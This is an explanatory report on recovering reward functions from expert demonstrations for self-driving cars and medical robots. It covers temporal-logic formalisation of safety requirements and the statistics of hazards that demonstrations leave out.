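# Recovering and verifying reward functions from demonstrations for safety-critical controllers

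## The task and the ideas it rests on

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from recordings of how they act. It yields a reward function, which is a formula that scores each step of behaviour. An optimisation program can then search for the behaviour with the highest total score. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned it into a way of training controllers that perform about as well as the expert they learn from.

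Builders of self-driving cars and medical robots have a particular interest in recovering reward functions from demonstrations, because they need an objective to optimise and it is hard to write one down. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel and wear on the vehicle among the things a driving objective has to combine into a single number. Most drivers could not say how many seconds of delay are worth one hard brake, but they make that trade-off at every junction, so their driving could be used to estimate it. However, these machines are also safety-critical, meaning that their mistakes can injure people, and experts seldom record demonstrations in the situations where that happens.

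### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form for robots. The table gives the parts of the process for a car and for a robot that steers a catheter, a thin tube that doctors pass through a blood vessel.

| Term | Meaning | Car | Catheter robot |
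|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next | Position, speed, nearby road users | Tip position, shape of the vessel, force on its wall |
| Action | What the controller can do at one step | Brake, hold speed, steer | Advance, withdraw, rotate |
| Transition model | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | Stopping distance on a wet road; how often someone steps out | How the tip moves when the far end turns |
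| Controller (policy) | The rule that chooses an action in each state | Driving software | Steering software |
| Trajectory | The states and actions of one run, in order | One drive | One procedure |
| Feature | A measured quantity that enters the reward | Delay, distance to a pedestrian, collision or none | Contact force, elapsed time, distance to the target |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. If a child who was visible a second ago is now behind a van, the state must still represent the child in some form, or the controller will treat the street as empty. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produced.

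The reward function gives each step a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run. (Control engineers more often speak of cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed.) Many methods discount the later steps:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. If a car's controller acts ten times a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.99, and less than 0.003% as much when γ = 0.9. A low γ can therefore all but remove a hazard from the calculation while there is still time to avoid it. Because the transition model involves chance, the same controller can earn different returns on different runs, and the optimal controller is the one with the highest average return.

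The simplest and most common kind of reward is a weighted sum of features. A quantity that no feature measures has no influence on the reward, whatever the weights. For example, if the reward for a catheter controller includes only time and distance to the target, a run that tears the vessel wall gets the same reward as a gentle run that matches it on both.

### Copying the actions or recovering the objective

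Behavior cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations, and it does not involve a reward function. An engineer fits a model that maps each recorded state to the action the expert took there. This is often effective, but its best-known weakness is drift. Small errors carry the car off the expert's path into states that the recordings barely cover, where the errors grow. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the partly trained controller runs, the expert supplies the right action for every state it reached, and the engineer retrains the model on the enlarged data. This is practical in a simulator, but probably no one would agree to it with a catheter in a patient.

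Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the objective. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from a few expert routes. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at one the expert never visited. A recovered reward might capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot can apply that preference on any street.

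This is the main reason for wanting the objective. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Some evidence supports the claim that it is transferable. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A controller trained to imitate the expert's pattern of states and actions failed completely, while a method that separates out the reward let the robot develop a new crawling gait. The largest real-world application that they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

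However, a reward that fits the demonstrations does not necessarily transfer to a new environment. The logarithm of the probability with which the expert chooses each action can always serve as the reward, but using it amounts to copying the expert. Rawat and Rust show that this reward fits the recorded behaviour perfectly but mispredicts what the expert would do in a changed environment, because it mixes the expert's preferences with the dynamics of the original environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, demonstrations from one environment determine only part of the reward, and the result carries over only to environments where largely the same part matters.

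Engineers can also read and criticise an explicit objective before anything moves. Knox and colleagues reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on training cars by trial and error, and found that 13 included terms that reward a style of driving instead of an outcome. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. This flaw could be found without training a controller. Researchers had written these rewards by hand, but the same criticism would apply to a reward inferred by a program. How much an engineer can learn by reading a reward depends on its form. A reward with 360 million parameters is much harder to read than one with two weights, but an engineer can still use it to score pairs of runs and see which one scores higher.

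### What a careful expert leaves out

The central difficulty is that demonstrations contain little information about what the expert avoids. A good driver's log contains no collisions, so it has no examples to show how bad a collision is. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, measured the effect on a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, where a simulated expert travels from one corner to the opposite one and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. They ran Abbeel and Ng's method on 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The recovered reward distinguished the goal but scored the unsafe cells much like their neighbours. The resulting controller had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's own controller. At that rate, the expert would not have produced 10,000 safe runs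 by chance, so the demonstrations must have included only successes. Zhou and Li remark that human experts also tend to demonstrate only successes. More data of the same kind would hardly have helped. The problem is still open for robots that learn only by watching. According to *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), existing methods of that type have no explicit mechanism for avoiding unsafe states while they learn.

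### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who reports that a recovered reward "works" may be answering any of these:

1. Does the recovered reward match the expert's?
2. Does it agree with the written safety requirements, so that runs which break them score worse than comparable runs which keep them?
3. Does the controller built from it meet those requirements?

A reward can match the expert's exactly and still conflict with the requirements, because experts may habitually break them. If the recorded drivers routinely do 55 in a 50 zone to save time, a reward that matches theirs will score 55 above 50. Conversely, a reward that an engineer writes from the traffic code may agree with every requirement but be very different from the reward any driver pursues.

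A controller can behave unsafely even when its reward agrees with the requirements. In Zhou and Li's grid, the expert's own reward gives the unsafe cells low scores, but a controller that optimises it, with no recovery error, still enters an unsafe cell with a probability of 24.6%. That controller would satisfy a 25% cap on this probability but not a 20% cap. The reward trades risk against other things, whereas someone sets the cap separately and, as Zhou and Li point out, may set or revise it after training. An inaccurate transition model can also lead to unsafe behaviour. If the model assumes dry roads, the controller will brake too late in the rain, however good the reward is.

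A controller can also pass a test when it was built from the wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method yields a controller that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though the method may never recover that reward. This may be good enough on familiar roads if the expert meets the requirements and the features capture what the requirements are about. It gives little assurance on unfamiliar roads, because an engineer would optimise the same wrong reward again for a new vehicle or a new city. A pass on one run may also be luck. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) describes a run that would have passed a test counting only collisions, in which the controller slowed to get round an obstruction at a crosswalk, made no allowance for anyone hidden behind it, sped up again and narrowly missed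 a pedestrian.

### A car at a crosswalk

A crosswalk with a blocked view is small enough to work through with numbers. A car approaches, and a parked van hides part of the kerb. The controller has two actions. Slowing costs 4 seconds and always leaves room to stop. Keeping speed costs no time, but if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van the car hits them. Traffic counts put that at 1 crossing in 10,000. The reward has two features, delay and collision, and there is no discounting:

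reward = −a × (delay in seconds) − b × (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise)

The delay weight a and the collision weight b are the unknowns. Each combination of action and event then has a definite score.

| | No pedestrian steps out | A pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | −4a | −4a |
| Keep speed | 0 | −b |

The recordings cover 100 crossings by an expert driver, who slowed in 90 and kept speed in 10. No pedestrian ever stepped out, so the data include nothing from the right-hand column, which has the only cell containing b. The recordings therefore give only indirect evidence about b, through the driver's willingness to lose 4 seconds in case a pedestrian stepped out. The driver may also have had other reasons for slowing, such as steering round the van.

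The numbers are invented, but the situation is common in research. Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi (2014), in *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to streets where pedestrians suddenly run out in front of cars. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) uses a zebra crossing behind a stationary vehicle as its safety-critical test in the driving simulator CARLA. The closest parallel is in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which pairs each hidden-pedestrian scene with a control scene. Its rule-based expert approaches identically in both, so the two scenes can't be told apart from its driving until the pedestrian emerges.

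### The order of work

For a car like this one, engineers would begin by restating the written safety requirements so that a program can decide whether a run or a controller meets them. Next they would compare the requirements with the recordings to find the hazards that the demonstrations leave out. It makes sense to fit a reward only after that, and to ask which other rewards fit the same recordings equally well. Some of what the expert respects may be better treated as a hard limit, which can be inferred separately. The reward then needs testing on its own, before the controller, because a fault is easier to find in a formula than in a moving car. The controller needs its own check against the same requirements. When either check fails, engineers can correct the reward or put a guard around the controller, and then rerun the checks. Self-driving vehicles and medical robots are the two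 fields to examine for how much of this people have done.

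## Turning written safety requirements into testable statements

Safety requirements come from traffic law, technical standards, device regulations and hospital protocols, and they are written in prose for readers who can fill gaps with common sense. A program can't do that, so an engineer has to restate each requirement as a formula over measured quantities before testing a reward or a controller against it. The engineer must choose a sensor, a threshold, a length of time and sometimes a tolerated probability, and any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail.

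### Where the requirements for cars come from

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the driving system to follow the traffic rules of the country it drives in. A Chinese test method, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, divides compliance with traffic rules into 12 driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria.

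The EU regulation also contains some numbers. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. This is a weak demand for the car at the crosswalk, since hitting someone at 30 km/h instead of 50 would satisfy it. Another clause requires the car to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but gives no number. (These figures are from the 2022 text; the European Union has since amended the annex that contains them.)

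In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms, and one is a global technical regulation that each country can bring into its own law in whole or in part. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, sets out that process. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in December 2026.

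Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, reports that the global text contains duties such as "shall not cause a collision" but no numerical performance thresholds. Instead, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The text prescribes no technology, so the same duties apply to learned and hand-written controllers. Regulators may adopt a guide to interpreting the rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

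Industry standards fill in some of the detail. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, covers only hazards from malfunctioning equipment and excludes nominal performance. A controller that runs exactly as trained but hits a pedestrian because its reward function did not account for pedestrians has not malfunctioned in this sense. The 2018 edition is still current. A third edition was at the working-draft stage (ISO stage 20.60) in March 2026, and UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027, with the software requirements adapted to machine learning.

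ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is more relevant to a recovered reward because it addresses hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design is inadequate, including when the specification is flawed. A reward that leaves out a hazard seems to be a flawed specification. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers how to build and judge a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It also covers the reliability of the hardware and software that machine learning depends on.

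### Where the requirements for medical robots come from

Medical-device rules regulate the manufacturer's process more than the robot's movements. Under ISO 14971 (current edition 2019), the manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from each, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria it sets itself. IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended in 2023) adds basic safety and performance requirements for surgical robots, but a robot that only presses an ultrasound probe against the skin may fall outside it.

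In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's quality-system rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The agency can also approve a plan for changes in advance, which matters for a component its maker expects to retrain. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. The EU's AI Act adds duties on data, human oversight and robustness for AI in devices that need outside assessment, but those duties did not yet apply in December 2026. None of these rules gives a force limit in newtons for a particular scan, so the engineer has to get that number from clinicians and experiments.

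Researchers have mostly not taken this step. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found explicit safety-constrained methods, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulation in fewer than 3% of the applied ones.

### Signals, thresholds and time windows

Under the EU regulation, a car must "maintain appropriate distances from other road users". To test this, an engineer first names the signals, here the car's speed v and the gap g to the vehicle in front.

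Engineers need to define the signal in each requirement carefully, because similar-sounding limits can refer to different things. The ultrasound robot in *Fully automated robotic ultrasound gallbladder imaging with subcostal scanning* stops when the force against its arm exceeds 20 N. In the clinical trial of *Real-time 3D US–CT fusion-based semi-automatic puncture robot system*, a sensor at the base of the probe never read more than 30 N. These readings come from different places on different machines, and an engineer can't use either number as a limit on the force at the patient's skin without knowing how the reading relates to that force.

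Next comes the threshold. The regulation has none for ordinary following, so the engineer might borrow the driving-school rule of a two-second gap, which requires g ≥ 2v. For vehicles that cut in, the regulation is much more exact. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v_rel is the closing speed, β = 6 m/s² is the car's braking, ρ = 0.1 s is the delay before it brakes and τ = 0.3 s is the time to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A clause like this is nearly a formula already.

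A requirement to keep a minimum following gap also needs a time window, which is easy to forget. When another car cuts in, the gap may briefly be too short through no fault of the car behind. An engineer has to decide whether that counts as a violation or whether the car behind has a few seconds to restore the gap.

### Choosing a logic

Temporal logics are languages for statements about how things change over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) introduces the two that robot researchers use most for judging a single run. The older one, linear temporal logic, combines statements that are true or false at each step, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four operators for time.

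| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then |

A rule for the crosswalk could be:

G (blocked → (slow U clear))

The formula means that whenever something blocks the view of the kerb, the car stays slow until the view is clear. It contains no numbers, so someone has to define "slow" separately and can only express "within three seconds" by counting time steps.

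Signal temporal logic removes both limitations. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry a time interval. The following-distance rule over five seconds becomes:

G[0,5] (g − 2v ≥ 0)

The logic also gives each run a robustness score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. For a basic statement, the score is the margin, here g − 2v in metres. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest score in its window, because the statement must hold throughout, and F takes the largest.

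Here is a short trace in which the car ahead slows down and the car behind reacts late.

| Time (s) | Speed v (m/s) | Gap g (m) | Required gap 2v (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 46 | 40 | +6 |
| 1 | 20 | 43 | 40 | +3 |
| 2 | 20 | 39 | 40 | −1 |
| 3 | 19 | 36 | 38 | −2 |
| 4 | 17 | 35 | 34 | +1 |
| 5 | 16 | 37 | 32 | +5 |

The smallest margin is −2, so the run violates the rule by 2 metres. Now suppose the engineer allows three seconds to restore the gap:

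G[0,2] F[0,3] (g − 2v ≥ 0)

In each three-second window starting at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, the car must have an adequate gap at some point. The largest margins in these windows are 6, 3 and 5 metres respectively. The same run now passes with a margin of 3 metres, the smallest of the three.

A robustness score reflects only one moment of the run, so a car that is 2 metres too close for one second scores the same as one that is 2 metres too close for ten minutes. If duration matters, the engineer has to include it in the formula.

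### A force limit for an ultrasound probe

Ultrasound shows why a requirement may need a lower limit as well as an upper one. According to *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, too little force spoils the image, while beyond a certain point more force barely improves it and can hurt the patient. Shahid and colleagues report a study with working forces of 0.5 to 5 N and a cap of 10 N. With f as the contact force, this gives two formulas:

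cap: G (f ≤ 10)

working range: G (f ≥ 0.5 ∧ f ≤ 5)

Suppose the patient breathes in during a scan and the sensor reads 3.0, 4.2, 5.8, 6.5, 4.6 and 3.1 N. The highest reading, 6.5 N, determines both scores, so the run satisfies the cap by 3.5 N and violates the working range by 1.5 N. It helps to keep the formulas separate because an engineer would probably accept this run and try to improve it, whereas a run that broke the cap should stop the robot.

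### Setting the tolerated probability

Linear and signal temporal logic judge one run at a time. Some requirements are instead about how often something may happen over all the runs a controller could produce, and for these engineers can use probabilistic computation tree logic. Its characteristic operator puts a limit on a probability. In Zhou and Li's grid, the cap of 25% on entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is:

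P≤0.25 [F≤64 unsafe]

Checking whether a given controller stays under that limit is a separate task. The logic also has limitations. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis prefer signal temporal logic partly because it applies to continuous quantities and can express time intervals.

The tolerated probability has to come from somewhere. The EU regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, from all causes together, as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market. Suppose the car passes one crosswalk with a blocked view per hour, that one collision in ten there is fatal, and that the engineer generously allows this single hazard the whole budget. The limit per crossing is then one collision in a million:

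P≤0.000001 [F collision]

A pedestrian steps out at 1 crossing in 10,000, so a controller that always keeps its speed exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. To meet the limit, it can do so at no more than 1% of these crossings. The expert in the recordings kept speed at 10 out of 100. If that rate is typical, the expert exceeds the limit by a factor of 10, and a reward that reproduced the rate perfectly would fail the requirement.

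### Deriving a distance, and ranking rules that conflict

A two-second gap is a rule of thumb. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed deriving the distance from the worst case instead. In their model, called responsibility-sensitive safety, the car in front may brake as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating and has yet to react. The smallest safe gap is:

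vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will then apply, and B is the front car's maximum braking. A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as prescribed when the gap becomes too short, is not to blame for a collision with the car ahead.

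The formula is precise, but its inputs are assumptions. At 3 seconds in the trace, v = 19 and the gap is 36 metres. Suppose that u = 17, ρ = 0.5, a = 2 and B = 8. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at b = 4 m/s² or more, it needs a gap of 41.7 metres and is almost 6 metres too close. If b is 6 m/s², it needs only 25.0 metres and has 11 to spare. Whether this car is judged safe therefore depends largely on the value chosen for b. The model also requires caution where visibility is poor, but applying that rule at the crosswalk means assuming how fast a hidden pedestrian might emerge.

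Requirements can also conflict. The EU regulation caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, but accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding it. In effect, it ranks avoiding a collision above comfort. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) separates hard requirements, which a run must always satisfy, from soft ones such as efficiency. It arranges both in a graph and gives more weight to requirements that have fewer others before them.

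Weights can still let a good score on one requirement make up for a violation of another. Suppose one run scores −1 on clearance from pedestrians and +6 on punctuality, and another scores +1 on both. Adding the scores ranks the first run higher, by 5 to 2. In their apprenticeship-learning paper, Puranic and colleagues penalize uneven scores by subtracting a factor λ times the differences between them. The first run then gets 5 − 7λ and the second still gets 2, so the safer run ranks higher only if λ is above about 0.43. An engineer would have to tune λ to get this ranking, even though it is clearly the right one.

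*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with a rulebook, a set of rules in order of priority, each of which measures how badly a run violates it. A program compares two runs on the higher-ranked rule first and considers a lower one only if the runs tie. If clearance ranks above punctuality, the second run wins whatever the punctuality scores are. Designers can also leave some rules unranked against each other. But a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule outweighs any difference on a lower one, so this works best when the high-ranked rules measure only real violations.

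### What resists formalisation

Some duties, such as "drive with due care" and the UN benchmark of a competent human driver, cannot be reduced to a threshold. Due care means driving as a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, which a court decides after the event. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules into formulas and uses legal sources to make vague terms concrete. This can work where courts have ruled often enough on similar cases. Elsewhere, engineers can write partial substitutes, such as a lower speed outside a school, but no list of substitutes amounts to due care, so it is better to also keep the original requirement and have people judge a sample of runs against it.

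Language models can do much of the translation from prose to symbols. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) reported accuracy above 95% with T5, a model far weaker than today's, after further training on each domain. They measured agreement with reference formulas that people had already accepted, so the result is no evidence that a model would choose the right threshold for "appropriate distances", because the sentence doesn't state one. It is sensible to have the model propose several readings, along with the runs that satisfy some readings but not others, and let an engineer or a lawyer choose.

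### Testing the formula itself

Even specialists can write a formula that looks precise but is wrong. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never enter a conference room while it is busy. They write the rule in symbols, without brackets, as "always busy implies not in the room". By the usual convention, "always" then applies only to "busy", so the formula merely forbids the robot from starting in the room if the room will be busy forever. A reader can infer that the intended rule is G (busy → ¬ in room), but a program would check the formula as printed.

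The most useful test is to run the formula on short traces that people have already labelled acceptable or unacceptable, including some close to the limit. This would expose a mistake in the ultrasound formulas above. The working-range formula fails every complete procedure, because the force is zero until the probe touches the patient. The correct version is G (scanning → (f ≥ 0.5 ∧ f ≤ 5)). However, a robot whose software never sets "scanning" to true would pass this version whatever force it applied. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and they can detect it by counting how often the condition before the arrow is true.

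Engineers can also deliberately introduce an error into a formula, such as by moving a threshold or swapping G for F, and recheck it against the labelled traces. If every verdict stays the same, the traces don't test the formula well enough to confirm the original. A solver can search for a run that satisfies several formulas at once. If no such run exists, the requirements contradict each other and need to be ranked or corrected. If one exists, an expert should review it, because a run that satisfies every formula but still looks dangerous points to a missing requirement.

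Finally, the engineer should score the expert demonstrations. *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations?*, a review of probe forces, cites a study that found an average of about 20 N in manual scanning and 5.5 N with robotic assistance. Typical manual recordings from that study would violate a 10 N cap. The cap may be too low for that kind of examination, or the operators may press harder than they need to. A clinician has to decide which before anyone fits a reward to the recordings. Otherwise, the reward may well favor forces near 20 N whether or not a good scan requires them.

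## Finding which hazards the demonstrations leave out

To find the hazards that the demonstrations leave out, an engineer counts, for each requirement, the recorded situations in which it could have been broken, and lists the hazards for which there are few or none. This is the same count that exposes a vacuous pass. Scoring the expert's runs against the formulas doesn't find these hazards because it only shows which requirements the expert breaks. The engineer makes the list before fitting a reward because a fitted reward gives a number for every situation, and the numbers for situations without data look just like the others.

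### The coverage table

Each hazard needs two counts: the number of opportunities, or recorded situations in which it could have arisen, and the number of times it did. Suppose the 100 recorded crossings all took place in dry weather and the car had no rear-facing sensor.

| Hazard | Opportunities | Events | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out after the car has slowed | 90 | 0 | 3.3% |
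| Pedestrian steps out while the car keeps its speed | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Pedestrian steps out on a wet road | 0 | 0 | None |
| Following car gets too close as this one slows | 90 | Not recorded | None |

The rows have to come from the requirements, because someone who starts from the recordings will list only what is in them. They also need the right level of detail. A single row for "pedestrians" would look full after an hour of driving in any city, because it would count everyone walking along the pavement. But if every combination of weather, speed and street has its own row, nearly all the rows will be empty.

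### Why a row is empty

Some events are rare in the places and conditions the recordings cover. More recording will eventually fill these rows, and the engineer can estimate how long that will take from outside statistics, such as the traffic counts for the crosswalk.

In other cases the expert prevents the hazard long before it develops. The driver slowed at 90 of the 100 crossings, so if a pedestrian had stepped out, the log would most likely show a car stopping comfortably. A surgeon who withdraws a catheter at the slightest resistance leaves no data on high contact forces. More recordings from the same expert do little to fill this gap, and a more careful expert widens it. The sign of such a gap is that the conditions that lead to the hazard are common in the data but the hazard never follows.

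Someone may also have discarded the failures. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *TW-CRL* that most methods for inferring a reward rely only on successful demonstrations, so whoever assembles the data has little reason to keep the rest. An engineer can sometimes detect this by calculating how likely it is that the recordings would contain no failures. If a complication occurs in 2% of catheter procedures, the chance that 500 recordings include none is about 1 in 24,000, so an archive of 500 without any has almost certainly lost its failures. The same must have happened with the 10,000 safe runs in Zhou and Li's grid. A simpler check is to ask how many runs the experts started and compare that with the number on file.

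Finally, the hazard may have occurred without the sensors measuring it. A video of an ultrasound scan does not record contact force, so a thousand videos could include dozens of scans that hurt the patient without the data showing it. If a car's log stores only the objects its software detected, a pedestrian it missed will not appear there. In such cases the table should say "not recorded", because a zero would look like evidence of safety.

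Collecting more driving data helps only when a hazard is missing because it is rare. If runs containing the hazard were discarded, they may still be stored somewhere. If the existing sensors didn't measure it, recording it requires a new sensor. If experts avoid the hazard early, someone has to create the situation artificially or learn about it another way.

### How many recordings a rare event takes

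If a pedestrian steps out with probability p at each crossing, independently of the others, the chance of n uneventful crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 uneventful crossings, the upper bound on how often someone steps out is about 3%, some 300 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The recordings are consistent with any rate from zero to one crossing in 34.

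Solving for n instead gives the number of crossings needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At the true rate this is about 30,000 crossings, or about 15 years of full-time driving for one person at the assumed rate of one such crossing per hour. That would record only a pedestrian stepping out. The collision weight b matters only if the driver has also kept speed, which happens at one crossing in ten, so recording both would take about 300,000 crossings and a real collision.

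These figures are optimistic because crossings are rarely independent. For example, thousands of recordings made outside a school at eleven in the morning reveal little about the same street when the children go home.

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's classic 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same arithmetic to how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Google's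 test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered roughly the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

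The human figures matter more to someone collecting demonstrations. Ninety-three crashes in 271 million miles is one per 2.9 million miles, so a team that records 10,000 miles of ordinary city driving has about a 0.3% chance of capturing one. The chance is presumably lower if the drivers are careful experts. Some rows are nearly empty even in Waymo's data, because its cities get no appreciable snow and it has driven few miles on freeways.

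The crash record also shows why each row needs an exact definition. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for crashes with a reported injury, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The two analyses probably differ in which crashes they count or in which human drivers they use for comparison.

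### Ways to fill a row

The obvious way to record how experts respond to missing hazards is simulation. An engineer can place a van by the kerb and send a pedestrian out from behind it a thousand times. The main costs are the simulator and the experts' time. But the pedestrian moves only as the programmer assumed, and a driver who can't hurt anyone may keep a speed they would never risk on a road. A reward fitted to such driving would give collisions too little weight. It can also give them far too much, because a driver who has met three running children in ten minutes will slow at every van, which looks extremely cautious if the fitting program uses the true rate of 1 in 10,000. It helps to include many uneventful crossings and check that the driver slows about as often as on the road.

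Reconstructing real crashes avoids having to invent the scenario. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash in the role of the driver who had started it and 82% in the role of the other. A reconstruction still needs an assumption about how everyone else would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. (A program can also search a simulator for failures, but for that there has to be a controller to test.)

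Near misses are real and much more common than crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes a video in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the robotaxi stops in time. Waymo says such events happen regularly at its scale, so a large fleet's logs routinely include a hazard that is missing from 100 crossings. These logs are good evidence of how often pedestrians emerge and how fast they move. They are poor demonstrations, though, because a reward fitted to the driving program's behaviour would reflect whatever objective its engineers gave it. By definition, near misses also include only cases in which there was enough room to avoid a crash.

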